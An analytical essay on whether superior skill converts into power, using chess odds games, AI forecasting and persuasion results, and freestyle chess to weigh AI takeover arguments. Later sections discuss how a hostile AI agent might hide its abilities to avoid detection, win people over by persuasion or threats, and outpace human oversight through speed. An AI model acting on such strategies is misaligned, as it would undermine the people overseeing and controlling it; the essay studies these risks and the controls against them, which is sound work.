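In mathematics, AI has now solved famous problems that people could not. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, was found with AI in November 2026. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). That settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

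In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts (2026) describes two more results from OpenAI, which settle what she calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is an algorithm for linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under fixed constraints, such as the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient. The number of arithmetic steps it needs grows only moderately with the number of constraints and unknowns, however many digits the figures have. The other result disproves a conjecture that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a many-sided shape in high dimensions. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, has verified the disproof.

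Generations of mathematicians had worked on these problems, so human mathematics was not close to its limit. The results also show that returns to skill can come in jumps. Grace had imagined problems graded by difficulty, where several people can solve level 9 and nobody can solve level 10. A system that reaches level 10 is only a little better than the best mathematician, but it can solve problems that no human can. Until a system reaches that level, extra skill seems to bring no progress on level 10 problems.

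Unlike AlphaZero, these systems did not start from nothing. A committee of five outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the committee thought OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. A theorem may also be as far from practical use as a protein structure is from a medicine. The linear programming result, for example, is a guarantee about the worst case, and may not make any airline's timetable quicker to compute.

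### Forecasting and persuasion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that a capable AI need not be powerful, make two predictions that test the other half of this account. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they suggest that chess is unusual and that in many fields people are already close to the limit set by chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

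By mid-2026, AI had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts professional forecasters at 36 on the scale used by the forecasting site Metaculus, and estimates that the best AI systems are at about 31. These systems are language models with software that guides them through a long research process. They were gaining about 0.9 points a month, which would close the gap in about six months. In Metaculus's spring tournament, people took the top two places and a system from the company Preseen came third. That system then fell to about 40th in the interim summer standings, which shows how much luck affects rankings based on fifty or so questions.

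AI was already slightly ahead on finance questions, and Preseen's system beat every human in one finance contest. It had also turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Its founder did not expect to repeat this, because the system had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. This is another form of diminishing returns, because a forecaster profits from other people's mistakes and the number of mistakes is limited.

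None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor yet, because AI can catch up with people without meaningfully outperforming them, and their prediction included teams. If AI levels off near the best human scores, they will look right about the role of chance. If it keeps improving, people were further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. According to the blog post, there should be a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

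The systems would still matter if their accuracy reached a ceiling. One forecast took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of human superforecasters might need weeks and tens of thousands of dollars. An agent that judged no better than the best human, but did so thousands of times a day, would have an advantage that tournament scores do not measure.

There is less evidence on persuasion. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much, noting how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. But dogs and small children are hard to persuade partly because, unlike adults, they can't follow an argument. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate online against either another person or the language model GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, it was usually more persuasive than the human debaters.

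That counts against the idea that ordinary people are near the limit of persuasion. But the human debaters were not trained persuaders, and people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. The prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. Testing it would require comparing AI with professional salespeople or con artists when the listener has something to lose. No ethics committee would approve the most informative version of that test.

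## How large a handicap can superior skill overcome?

An AI that reasoned better than any person could still lose to people, because people start with nearly all the money, factories and weapons. Chess players can weigh skill against resources in odds games, where the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces to give a weaker opponent a fair chance. Odds games between engines and people are the closest we have to a measurement of how much material superhuman skill can replace.

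### Sanders's estimate

Sanders's claim that a grandmaster would reliably beat AlphaZero if it played without its queen rests on a calculation in *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* AlphaZero's rating is about 3500. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, and a queen is worth nine or ten pawns. Playing without a queen should therefore lower AlphaZero's effective rating by about 2,000 points, to about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 would then have a 1,000-point lead, which gives an expected score of 99.7% under the Elo formula.

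The weak point is the assumption that a pawn is always worth the same number of rating points. titotal quotes Kaufman as saying that a handicap counts for less when the players are weaker. A knight is worth around 1,000 points if the player receiving it is an international master, the title below grandmaster. Kaufman, rated about 2400, could give a knight to students rated 1800, which makes it worth only 600. A player rated 1400 can give one to a player rated 1100, and among eight-year-olds a knight is worth perhaps 50 points. Weak players soon lose a piece by accident, so starting with an extra one makes little difference. titotal's father, a strong tournament player, could give his young child a queen and still win.

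So a given advantage in skill doesn't always make up for the same amount of material, because the value of extra resources depends on how well their owner can use them.

### An amateur with an extra queen

titotal's own experiment put a much weaker player against an engine. titotal converted some online ratings into an official rating of about 1100, and took Stockfish 14 to be 3549. With a gap of 2,449 points, the amateur's expected score in an ordinary game is:

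1 / (1 + 10^(2449/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^6.12) ≈ 1 in 1.3 million

Nobody has checked the formula for gaps this large. titotal thought the true chance was even lower, about the same as the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code.

With an extra queen, titotal won nine out of ten games against Stockfish. Stockfish had one second per move, and giving it more time did not help. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won two games and lost two. Without a rook, it won about twenty in a row before titotal drew a game, and titotal needed roughly thirty more games to win one. Without a knight, Stockfish won every game.

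The winning method was to trade pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points and a set without the queen is worth 30, so titotal began with 30% more. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 to 18, a 50% advantage. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left to create threats. An extra rook was much less useful, because a rook usually stays shut in its corner until late in the game. titotal was effectively playing the opening on equal terms, and had usually lost most of the advantage by the time the rook could join in.

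These samples are small. Nine wins in ten games are consistent with a true winning rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and two wins in four games are consistent with almost any rate. But the queen result is still far from what Sanders's calculation implies. Subtracting 2,000 points from Stockfish's rating leaves about 1550. A player rated 1550 should score 93% against one rated 1100, but Stockfish scored 10%.

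### An engine that sets no traps

Readers of titotal's essay soon explained why Stockfish had done so badly. Its search judges each move by the opponent's best possible reply. With equal forces this works extremely well, since a move that survives the best reply also survives any other. But a side without a queen is losing against best play whatever it does, and Stockfish has no way to prefer the losing moves that a human would find hard to punish.

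Suppose an engine playing without its queen has two possible moves. The first is a quiet move that certainly loses, but slowly. The second sets a trap that wins the opponent's queen unless the opponent finds the one good reply, in which case the engine loses faster. Stockfish plays the quiet move because it evaluates each move on the assumption that the opponent will reply well. A player who expected an amateur to miss the good reply one time in three would set the trap.

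*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on the chess site Lichess, explains the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time cannot be outguessed, but gains nothing from an opponent who always picks rock. Always playing paper would beat that opponent every round, but an opponent who noticed could switch to scissors.

Stockfish plays cautiously. A human master who had given up a queen would instead keep the pieces on the board, make the position confusing and wait for a mistake. titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than the engine in such games because a grandmaster could choose traps to suit the opponent.

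### Teaching an engine to expect mistakes

Volunteers connected with Leela have since built engines for odds games. They began by adjusting a setting named "contempt", which makes Leela play as though it were facing a weaker opponent. About a year later they began training separate networks for these games.

In the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman and Kolby McGowan, one of the project's developers, describe the project. In the training games, one side plays without a piece and a network that imitates people plays the other side. The two never swap colours, so Leela's network learns to play with a missing piece for one colour and learns how humans tend to play for the other. Between 100,000 and 500,000 games are enough because the developers start from an existing strong network.

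They also had to change the search. Joshi (2025) reports in *Search-contempt* that Leela's usual tree search played worse at queen odds if it ran for too long. A longer search finds better replies for the opponent, so the engine starts to rate its traps as hopeless and goes back to playing like an ordinary engine.

Joshi stopped the imaginary opponent from improving during the search. Suppose that, at one of the opponent's decisions, the search has made six visits to a tempting capture that loses and four to the correct reply. The usual search would go on to find that the capture is bad and send almost all further visits to the correct reply. Joshi's version keeps the split at six to four. If the trap is worth +1 when it works and −1 when it fails, its value stays at 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 instead of sinking towards −1. The search still improves the engine's own moves.

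The two kinds of search won these shares of their queen-odds games against one fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Usual search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

More computing power helped only when the engine continued to account for likely mistakes by its opponent. According to Joshi, the new search added about 150 rating points against people online.

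The model of the opponent is still crude. McGowan explains that the search assumes the human will always be equally weak, and that the network represents only which moves people are likely to play.

This helps explain some of Leela's strange play. In one position in the Lichess article, it retreats a knight to avoid a trade, even though the retreat worsens its position. It also aims for pawn structures that few people have studied. A player as strong as Leela would probably exploit both habits.

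In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a thread he began, Kaufman (2025) argues that the odds engines do not depend only on human weakness. The side with less material should avoid even trades against any opponent, he says, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. Against traditional engines, too, he says the odds engines give odds better than normal engines do, though the difference is probably smaller. The improvement therefore comes partly from practice at playing with less material and partly from exploiting the mistakes people tend to make.

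### Results against strong players

The new engines have faced some of the best players in the world. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes an unofficial match with the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, among the strongest players alive, played the engine at several handicaps, and *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports the games in which it started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the results of the largest slow event, held there in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers a prize contest in which Leela gave up its queen and its opponent only a knight.

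| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Opponent's time per game | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 18 | 83% |
| Knight | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 16 | 88% |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 14 | 68% |
| Rook | Jerusalem players | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 31 | 71% |
| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 34 | 41% |

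For comparison, an earlier engine, Komodo, scored 33% in 21 games when it gave grandmasters a knight at about the same speed as in Lenderman's match. Before Nakamura's match, players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% against Leela in 80 fast games with an extra knight, without winning any. Nakamura expected an extra rook to help him more than it did. He also had the first move in eight of the fourteen rook games, which made the handicap in those games even larger.

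The Jerusalem games are the most useful for judging skill against material, because the humans had plenty of time and prize money gave them a reason to try. In the games it played without a rook, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The players' average rating was 2166, which gives Leela a performance rating of 2321, the rating at which a player would be expected to get that score. Against titled players, its performance rating was 2417. Many of the players were teenagers, whose official ratings often lag behind their strength, so Leela's true performance ratings may be higher. Leela ran on a home computer, played up to a dozen games at once and took only seconds per move.

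Leela lost when the human managed to simplify to a winning ending. In the other games, it kept the position so complicated that its opponent eventually overlooked something. An extra rook wins by force in theory, but the players in Jerusalem needed nearly faultless play to win with one. Lichess scores players' accuracy out of 100, based on how little their moves lose according to Stockfish's evaluation. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97, and some lost with 92.

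The queen-for-knight contest offered $300 to the first titled player who came out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, which were played at three minutes a side. The organisers then added a second per move, and more than 400 games followed at that speed. Only Xiong, who is among the world's best at fast chess, won the prize. He had a losing record on his first day but finished with 20 points to Leela's 14. The next best player scored 25 points to Leela's 32. The games that people won against Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

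### How far to trust these results

Nearly all the reports come from Kaufman or others on the project. Kaufman runs the engines on home computers, writes their opening moves and tunes their settings, and he put up the prize for the queen-for-knight contest. This involvement is a reason for caution about estimates of what Leela could do, but there is much less reason to doubt the scores, since the opponents are well-known players and anyone can replay the games on Lichess.

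The short time limits are a bigger problem. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), a veteran chess programmer objected that games of a few minutes prove nothing, because people make blind errors at that speed. Kaufman replied that strong players are hard to recruit for long games, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. But he agreed that Leela's performance would fall by several hundred points in longer games, and that people who lose with an extra queen have usually made a fairly obvious blunder.

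Joel Benjamin's games against Leela show how much thinking time matters. Benjamin, a former US champion rated about 2485, played 77 games with an extra knight and ten minutes on the clock, plus three seconds a move. He won one, drew 14 and lost 62, a score of about 10% (Kaufman, 2024, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). In January 2025 he played an eight-game match at the same handicap with about seven times as long to think, and after seven games he led 4 to 3 (Blass, 2025, later in the same thread).

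Leela's results at rook odds support the same conclusion. In 59 fast games against players in the world's top 50, its performance rating was 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Strong humans usually play about 500 points worse in fast chess than in slow chess, so playing for complications seems to widen the gap a little.

Ratings from different scales can't be compared directly. For the same queen-for-knight games, Leela's performance rating is about 2582 on the official scale for fast chess, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. Comparing the Chess.com figure with Magnus Carlsen's official record of 2882 would wrongly suggest that Leela plays better than Carlsen even after giving up a queen for a knight.

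### What modelling the opponent changed

An amateur rated 1100 beat Stockfish nine times out of ten with an extra queen. Against the Leela engine trained for the same handicap, a human needs a rating of about 2400, close to international master strength, to break even in fast games. Judging by the rook results, the break-even rating would be about 600 points lower in slow games, or about 1800. An amateur rated 1100 could then expect to score about two points in a hundred games. This estimate is rough because nobody has measured the 600-point difference at queen odds, but it is far below the 90% the amateur scored against Stockfish.

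The machines were still the same kind of chess engine, but they had gained experience of playing with less material and an estimate of how people make mistakes. The earlier estimate for claim C (that enough skill overcomes any lack of resources) therefore had to allow for a better engine.

Language models learn from text that includes accounts of how people get fooled, bribed and distracted. In this respect a general agent would be more like the Leela odds engines, which practiced against imitation humans, than like Stockfish. But that practice took hundreds of thousands of games, and people noticed and fixed the engine's weakness. An agent planning to take power would have no practice takeovers to learn from, though it could rehearse parts of its plan, such as persuading somebody, on simulated people.

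Having more pieces is still an advantage. Benjamin scored 94% with an extra queen in ten-minute games, so Sanders's prediction holds up for a grandmaster who has some time to think. Sanders was right that AlphaZero's skill would have a limit, but his estimate of 1500 was probably too low for a well-prepared engine playing without its queen. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, Leela is evenly matched with an international master when it gives up a rook, and with a strong grandmaster, rated about 2600, when it gives up a knight.

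Players disagree about how far these limits can move. In *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, a discussion from October 2025, Blass says that Leela would still lose slow games to the very best humans if it started without a knight. Members of the Leela team expect it to beat them one day even if it starts without a rook. Blass doubts that any engine will beat them without a knight, and expects that top players would learn from a first match and do better in the second. Engines have already passed several such limits, but each further step depends on people making mistakes, and the best players make few when they have enough time.

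That suggests another reading of the Jerusalem accuracy scores, in which the handicap that skill can overcome depends on how well the richer side plays. People could then improve their chances against a hostile AI by making fewer mistakes, even without gaining resources. One reader of titotal's essay gave an example of a richer side that plays badly. Strategy game designers often give the computer player far more resources than the human, who still wins reliably. titotal draws a more hopeful lesson, that a weaker AI under human control might defeat a cleverer one that had escaped, if people gave the weaker one enough resources.

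### How real conflict differs from chess

Chess leaves out most of what decides conflicts between people, and the omissions do not all help the same side.

Both chess players see the whole board, but the weaker side in a real conflict could hide. A reader of titotal's essay argued that no superintelligence would reveal the fight until it was sure of winning. This difference favours the AI, probably more than any other, because a human advantage in weapons or money is useless against a threat that nobody has noticed. But the AI would have to hide inside computers that people own. Unlike Leela's opponents, these people can read its messages, restrict its access and test it in situations that it cannot tell from real ones, and the more they do so, the less secrecy helps the AI.

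Unlike chess pieces, people can change sides. An AI could pay, persuade or threaten them, and it would face several billion people with conflicting interests rather than one player commanding sixteen pieces. This favours the cleverer side if it is better at winning people over, which the evidence on persuasion only partly supports. People can also find allies, including other AI systems. Trustworthy systems would help them, but if those systems sided with the hostile AI, people could lose much of their advantage at once.

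New technology also helps the AI, but slowly. Unlike a chess player, who can't invent a new piece during a game, a real opponent might design a weapon or find a cheaper way to make one. Turning an idea into a machine takes materials, workshops and experiments, and people control nearly all of these at the start. An AI that people discovered early would have little time to benefit from its inventions.

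Chess players also take turns, so a fast thinker gains nothing by finishing early except time on the clock. In a real conflict both sides act at once, and an AI could take hundreds of steps on a computer network before a committee could meet. The odds games give some idea of how much this speed could matter. With an extra knight, Benjamin was losing badly when he had ten minutes and was slightly ahead when he had an hour. An AI that could force people to make every decision at blitz speed would get a similar advantage. It could do this in a cyberattack or a financial panic, but not with a shipment of steel, which takes the same time however clever the buyer is. Thinking fast also does little against physical force that is already under way, such as titotal's example of a missile heading for the AI's server farm.

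The biggest advantage people gain outside chess is that they can change the rules. Leela's opponents may not switch it off, give themselves an extra queen or make rooks move like bishops. Governments and companies can cut off electricity, freeze bank accounts, replace a forged currency and ban a tactic that has just succeeded against them. The AI might find gaps in the rules that nobody had noticed, and it could change the rules itself if it gained control of the institutions or machines that enforce them. Until then, people keep that power, but it helps only if they agree to use it in time.

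People can also learn from defeats in chess. titotal lost dozens of games before beating Stockfish with an extra rook, and Xiong prepared for the queen-for-knight contest by playing many one-minute games against Leela at full queen odds. People might learn in the same way from a small incident with an AI, but they would not get another chance after a defeat in which they lost control. An AI that people caught and shut down would not get another chance either, though its successors might learn from what had happened to it.

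The size of the handicap is the hardest part of the chess comparison to apply to AI agents. In chess, the odds set the same starting handicap in every game, and Leela can reduce it only by winning material when its opponent makes mistakes. An AI agent's handicap would depend partly on what people chose to give it. A company that finds an agent useful may let it spend money, run programs on thousands of computers and write to customers, which would reduce the agent's handicap without it having to outplay anyone.

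## Did human operators supply the missing agency?

The second reply to the main objection is that the person running a chess engine supplies the agency it lacks. A person with Stockfish on a laptop has goals beyond the board, a model of the world and the means to act, along with better chess than any human has ever played. If we treat the person and the engine as a single agent, such agents have existed for decades, and anybody can become one by downloading a free program. None of them has gained decisive power, so according to this reply, the narrow cases are evidence about agents after all.

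How good the evidence is depends on what the operators were trying to do and what stopped them from getting more.

### Players who cheat

The simplest such pair is a player who secretly consults an engine. The player sets the goal, usually a prize or a higher rating, makes the moves the engine suggests, and keeps any gain. *The Departed Queen*, a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes a history of cheating in chess that describes an early suspected case. In January 1999, leading players were talking about a German amateur rated below 2000 who had won a strong tournament ahead of several grandmasters. His results matched those of a player rated 2630. By the Elo formula, someone rated 2000 should score less than 3% against such a player, so the victory alone made people suspicious.

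The more of a chess engine's strength cheats use, the easier they are to catch. Kasparov writes in The New York Review of Books (2010) that chess websites normally run programs that analyse players' moves and calculate probabilities to detect computer help. A cheat who wants to keep winning therefore has to limit their use of the engine, and even then can win only what chess tournaments offer.

An AI agent hiding its abilities would face a similar trade-off, since using them could give it away. But while investigators can compare a chess cheat's moves with an engine's, they would have nothing to compare with a plan no one had seen before.

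### Freestyle chess

Kasparov wanted people and engines to work together openly. In 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with a computer beside the board for each player. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov had been better at calculating tactics, and he lost that advantage when both players had computers.

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that people could enter with any mix of teammates and computers. Strong grandmasters entered with several machines each. Kasparov reports that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. But the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs with US ratings of 1685 and 1398. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they used three computers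 and four engines. In the final they beat a grandmaster and his partner, who was rated above 2600, by 2½ to 1½.

Stephen and Cramton won the $10,000 first prize, as they describe in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*. Kasparov credits their skill at getting the computers to look very deeply into positions. They also chose the goal, directed the machines and made the final decisions. This is a clear case of operators supplying something the engines lacked.

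Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) lists what the human contributed. A person could tell the engine which lines to search further and when to stop and move, and could prepare a trap against an opponent's known opening moves. Most usefully, they could notice where two engines disagreed and have both search deeper there.

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan tried to measure the benefit of human operators in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used Stockfish 4, a later engine, to judge 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers playing alone. Freestyle teams had 85 of the top 100 performances when ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, but they did slightly worse than the computers when ranked by the average size of their errors. Many of the computer games had longer time limits, which may explain the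 difference.

A person didn't have to be good at chess to help a chess engine. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, followed 112 players through ordinary tournaments, ones where they could consult engines, and ones where engines played alone after people had chosen and tuned them. In ordinary games, a rating 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. Once engines were involved, the player's rating made almost no difference. Some people were consistently better than others at working with engines, but this ability was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their skill at chess. The share of draws rose from 39% in ordinary games to 54% with engines as advisers and 77% with engines playing alone.

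The human contribution then shrank. Marginal Revolution reports that by 2013 some players thought people no longer added anything in 90-minute games, though they still did when they had a day for each move. Barak and Edelman observe that there seem to have been no major tournaments of this kind since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would be unnecessary. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says that the human became useless around 2013 and that the gap has widened since.

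Operators' results in slow chess used to differ a great deal, but now they hardly differ. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards recalls winning a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. Nearly every top correspondence game is now a draw, so it is hard to tell whether the person still contributes anything.

An operator can do as well as the engine by playing every move it suggests. This is safe in chess because the engine's moves can't serve any goal outside the game. A company that accepted every suggestion from a general agent would also perform as well as the agent, but the company would no longer be in control. If the agent had goals of its own, the company might serve those instead.

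### Laboratories with AlphaFold

Laboratories are a better test than chess players because their results can change the world outside a game. In Andrea Pauli's zebrafish study, the researchers chose the question, tested AlphaFold's prediction by experiment and made a discovery. DeepMind gained prestige, and two of its researchers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Neither the operators of chess engines nor DeepMind gained much power over anyone else. DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions to the public, so rival laboratories could use them too, and the slower steps of drug development remained.

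### Why the operators gained so little

Krakowski and colleagues use a theory from business research to explain why engines stopped giving anyone an advantage. A resource brings a lasting advantage only if competitors can't easily get it too, and copying a chess engine costs almost nothing, so Topalov's computer cancelled Kasparov's advantage in León. Operators who use the same tools could therefore fail to get ahead of each other even if superhuman skill were extremely valuable.

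A fairer test would involve an operator who had a superhuman tool before anyone else, in a field where skill is profitable. Preseen's forecasting system comes close to this. It grew its stake more than 50,000-fold, to $2 million, before similar systems began to compete with it. That sum is far from decisive power, but the result suggests that chess operators' small gains were due more to chess than to any limit on what superhuman skill can achieve.

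Another limit is that each operator had superhuman help with only one kind of task. Suppose gaining power requires success at five tasks: raising money, breaking into computers, avoiding detection, winning allies and organising supplies. If a capable person has an independent 50% chance at each, the whole plan succeeds about 3% of the time. A tool that raises one of those chances to 99% doubles this to about 6%, though a chess engine would not raise any of them. An agent with a 99% chance at each of the five would succeed 95% of the time. Someone who had seen only people with one superhuman tool could badly underestimate such an agent.

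The operators also weren't trying to gain power. Cramton and Stephen wanted to win a tournament, and Pauli's team wanted to understand fertilisation. Stockfish would be of little use to someone trying to seize a country. Such a person would also have to sleep, trust accomplices and worry about prison. An AI agent might face fewer of these limits, though people could impose others on it.

The reply therefore only slightly lowers the probability of claim A, that a superhuman general agent would gain decisive power. Human operators had goals and could act on the world, which is a reason to lower the earlier estimate of a 0.99 chance of seeing no such power even if A is true. But even at 0.95, a 50% belief in A would fall only to 48.7%, compared with 49.7% at 0.99.

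### People with tools against AI agents

A stronger version of the reply is that people who face a hostile AI agent in the future will have AI of their own. Barak and Edelman argue that the contest to consider is between AI with long-term goals and humans aided by AI with short-term goals. Humans would lose control only if, in several important fields, AIs with long-term goals were much more useful than any AI without them. Otherwise, people could keep up with a capable AI that had long-term goals by using the safer kind.

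They give some reasons to think that people could supply the missing agency. Short-term AI could help programmers write provably secure software, which would make hacking harder for both human criminals and AI agents. It could also monitor other AIs for signs of trouble. Engineers might extract useful parts from a system with long-term goals without keeping the goals. Checking an answer is also usually easier than finding it. Discovering quantum mechanics took thousands of years and several scientific revolutions, yet undergraduates can now learn it.

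Grace similarly argues that an AI agent's lead over people depends on the tools those people have. An agent that made art in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 with the latest image generator. If people keep getting tools that match what agents can do, an agent may never have an overwhelming lead.

Grace thinks agents would still have some advantages. If training tends to produce agents whether or not anyone wants them, a tool with the same abilities might not exist. An agent can also fit each part of a job to the final goal, whereas a tool does its part without information about that goal. In the five-part plan above, a person with five separate tools would have to fit the parts together.

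Using a tool also takes time. Someone who is quick at mental arithmetic will use it in the supermarket, where other people won't bother to take out a calculator. But anyone buying a house will use a calculator. Grace concludes that the delay matters for brief, frequent tasks but very little for large, important ones.

However, a large task can consist of many brief ones. An agent that needs one second for each of 1,000 decisions finishes in about 17 minutes, but if a person spends a minute approving each decision, the work takes about 17 hours. The delay would not matter much when planning a factory, but it could be decisive when defending a computer network.

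Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They expect that if a person had to approve every action, the person would usually approve them without real scrutiny, or the system would lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer other controls, such as monitoring, regular audits, automatic shut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. Their example of a job that needs superhuman speed is controlling a nuclear reactor, where automatic systems do the fast parts and people remain in charge of the whole.

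This is a good answer for a reactor, because engineers know what its automatic systems will do. It is less reassuring for AI that acts in open-ended situations. Barak and Edelman's short-term AI already includes systems that drive cars and trade shares without human approval for each action. People aided by such systems would be supervising agents, and would depend on those agents' goals staying narrow.

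### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think people confuse capability with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, when they argue about superintelligence. They accept that AI's capability will probably grow without limit, but think people can prevent its power from growing too. They say people who fear superintelligence have mostly given up on keeping power from a very capable AI and instead try to make sure it has good aims.

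Narayanan and Kapoor note that people today can change the planet's climate, although their brains are much like those of their distant ancestors. They attribute the difference to knowledge and technology, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

They acknowledge that chess is an exception, because a person working with an engine can hardly do better than accept its moves. They attribute this to the limited speed of human thought, which they believe is irrelevant in most areas. In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on human performance: computational limits in chess, limits intrinsic to the task in writing, and missing knowledge in medical research. Faster thinking alone would not remove the last two.

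The 2026 reply objects that comparing AI with "humans plus AI" makes the conclusion true by definition, since every improvement in AI also improves the human side. Kasparov argued for human-computer chess teams from 1998 until at least 2017, well after people had apparently stopped adding much to them. The reply adds that human slowness did not hold back protein structure prediction or theorem proving.

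The first criticism is right. Calling a person and an AI a team doesn't show whether the person still makes any decisions. The protein example is weaker, because the earlier methods that AlphaFold overtook were mostly computer programs too. The famous theorems that AI proved in 2026 are better evidence, because mathematicians had many years to think about them first.

Grace agrees that human power comes mostly from society. A Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Even with John von Neumann's help, it took a hundred thousand people several years to build the atomic bomb. An AI somewhat smarter than the smartest person would therefore be far less capable than a whole society.

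But AI agents could also use much of what people inherit from earlier generations. Grace guesses that they would be better than people at learning from humanity's written knowledge and at working together. They might still lack money, legal rights and positions of authority. If an agent's owner keeps everything it earns, the agent may make the owner rich without gaining any power itself. On this account, an agent stays weak because people deny it access to these things, and much of that protection would disappear if people granted it.

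In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so determine how fast its effects are felt. They disagree both with those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and with those who want to keep existing institutions as they are.

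For example, if clinical trials are what slows drug development, they want researchers to ask whether trials could be faster without becoming less safe. This is sensible, but it weakens the operator reply. Slow institutions protect people from a hostile agent partly by requiring human decisions, and reforms that let AI skip those decisions would remove some of that protection. Letting an agent both run a trial and approve the drug would be such a reform, though trials can also be made faster while people keep making those decisions.

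Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In their first tests, AI agents did open-ended research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers rejected. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

### Will tools stay tools?

The strong version of the reply depends on people continuing to use AI as a tool. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this in 2012. He pointed out that Google Maps calculates and displays a route, but the user does the driving. A general AI could similarly calculate which action would best serve some purpose and show its reasoning to a person, who would decide what to do. Karnofsky thought that people worried about AI takeover had neglected this option.

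The writer Gwern Branwen later replied that tools tend to become agents because agents are more useful. One reason is that having a person read and act on every recommendation is expensive and slow, so a company that lets its AI act can undercut one that doesn't. The other is that an AI thinks better and learns more when it can decide what to calculate, which data to look at and which experiment to run than when it waits for instructions. AlphaZero does something similar on a small scale when its search spends more time on promising moves.

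Freestyle chess fits the economic argument. People once improved on the engine's choices, but eventually they only slowed the engine down, first in fast games and then in slower ones. However, nobody risked anything by letting an engine play alone.

In other work, customers may prefer a system they can trust. Grace points out that employers often favour staff who predictably follow rules over staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. An agent whose aims nobody can verify is worth less for the same reason, even if its aims are good. Where mistakes are expensive, companies might therefore choose a person with a tool. Grace still recognises that agents are attractive because nobody has to work out what needs doing and then ask for it, as they would with a tool.

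These opposing pressures don't protect everyone equally. A company that chooses a dangerous agent gets all the profit from its speed but bears only part of the harm if people lose control of it. Caution that makes sense for society may therefore be too expensive for a single firm, unless laws or insurers make the firm pay for the risk.

In an online note, Narayanan calls the human bottleneck "a good thing" because it helps people stay in control. He thinks people don't need to supervise every task as long as they have enough opportunities for oversight throughout the process. He thinks this balance could break if AI systems did all the research needed to build their successors, with no people involved, and he suggests regulating that kind of closed loop directly.

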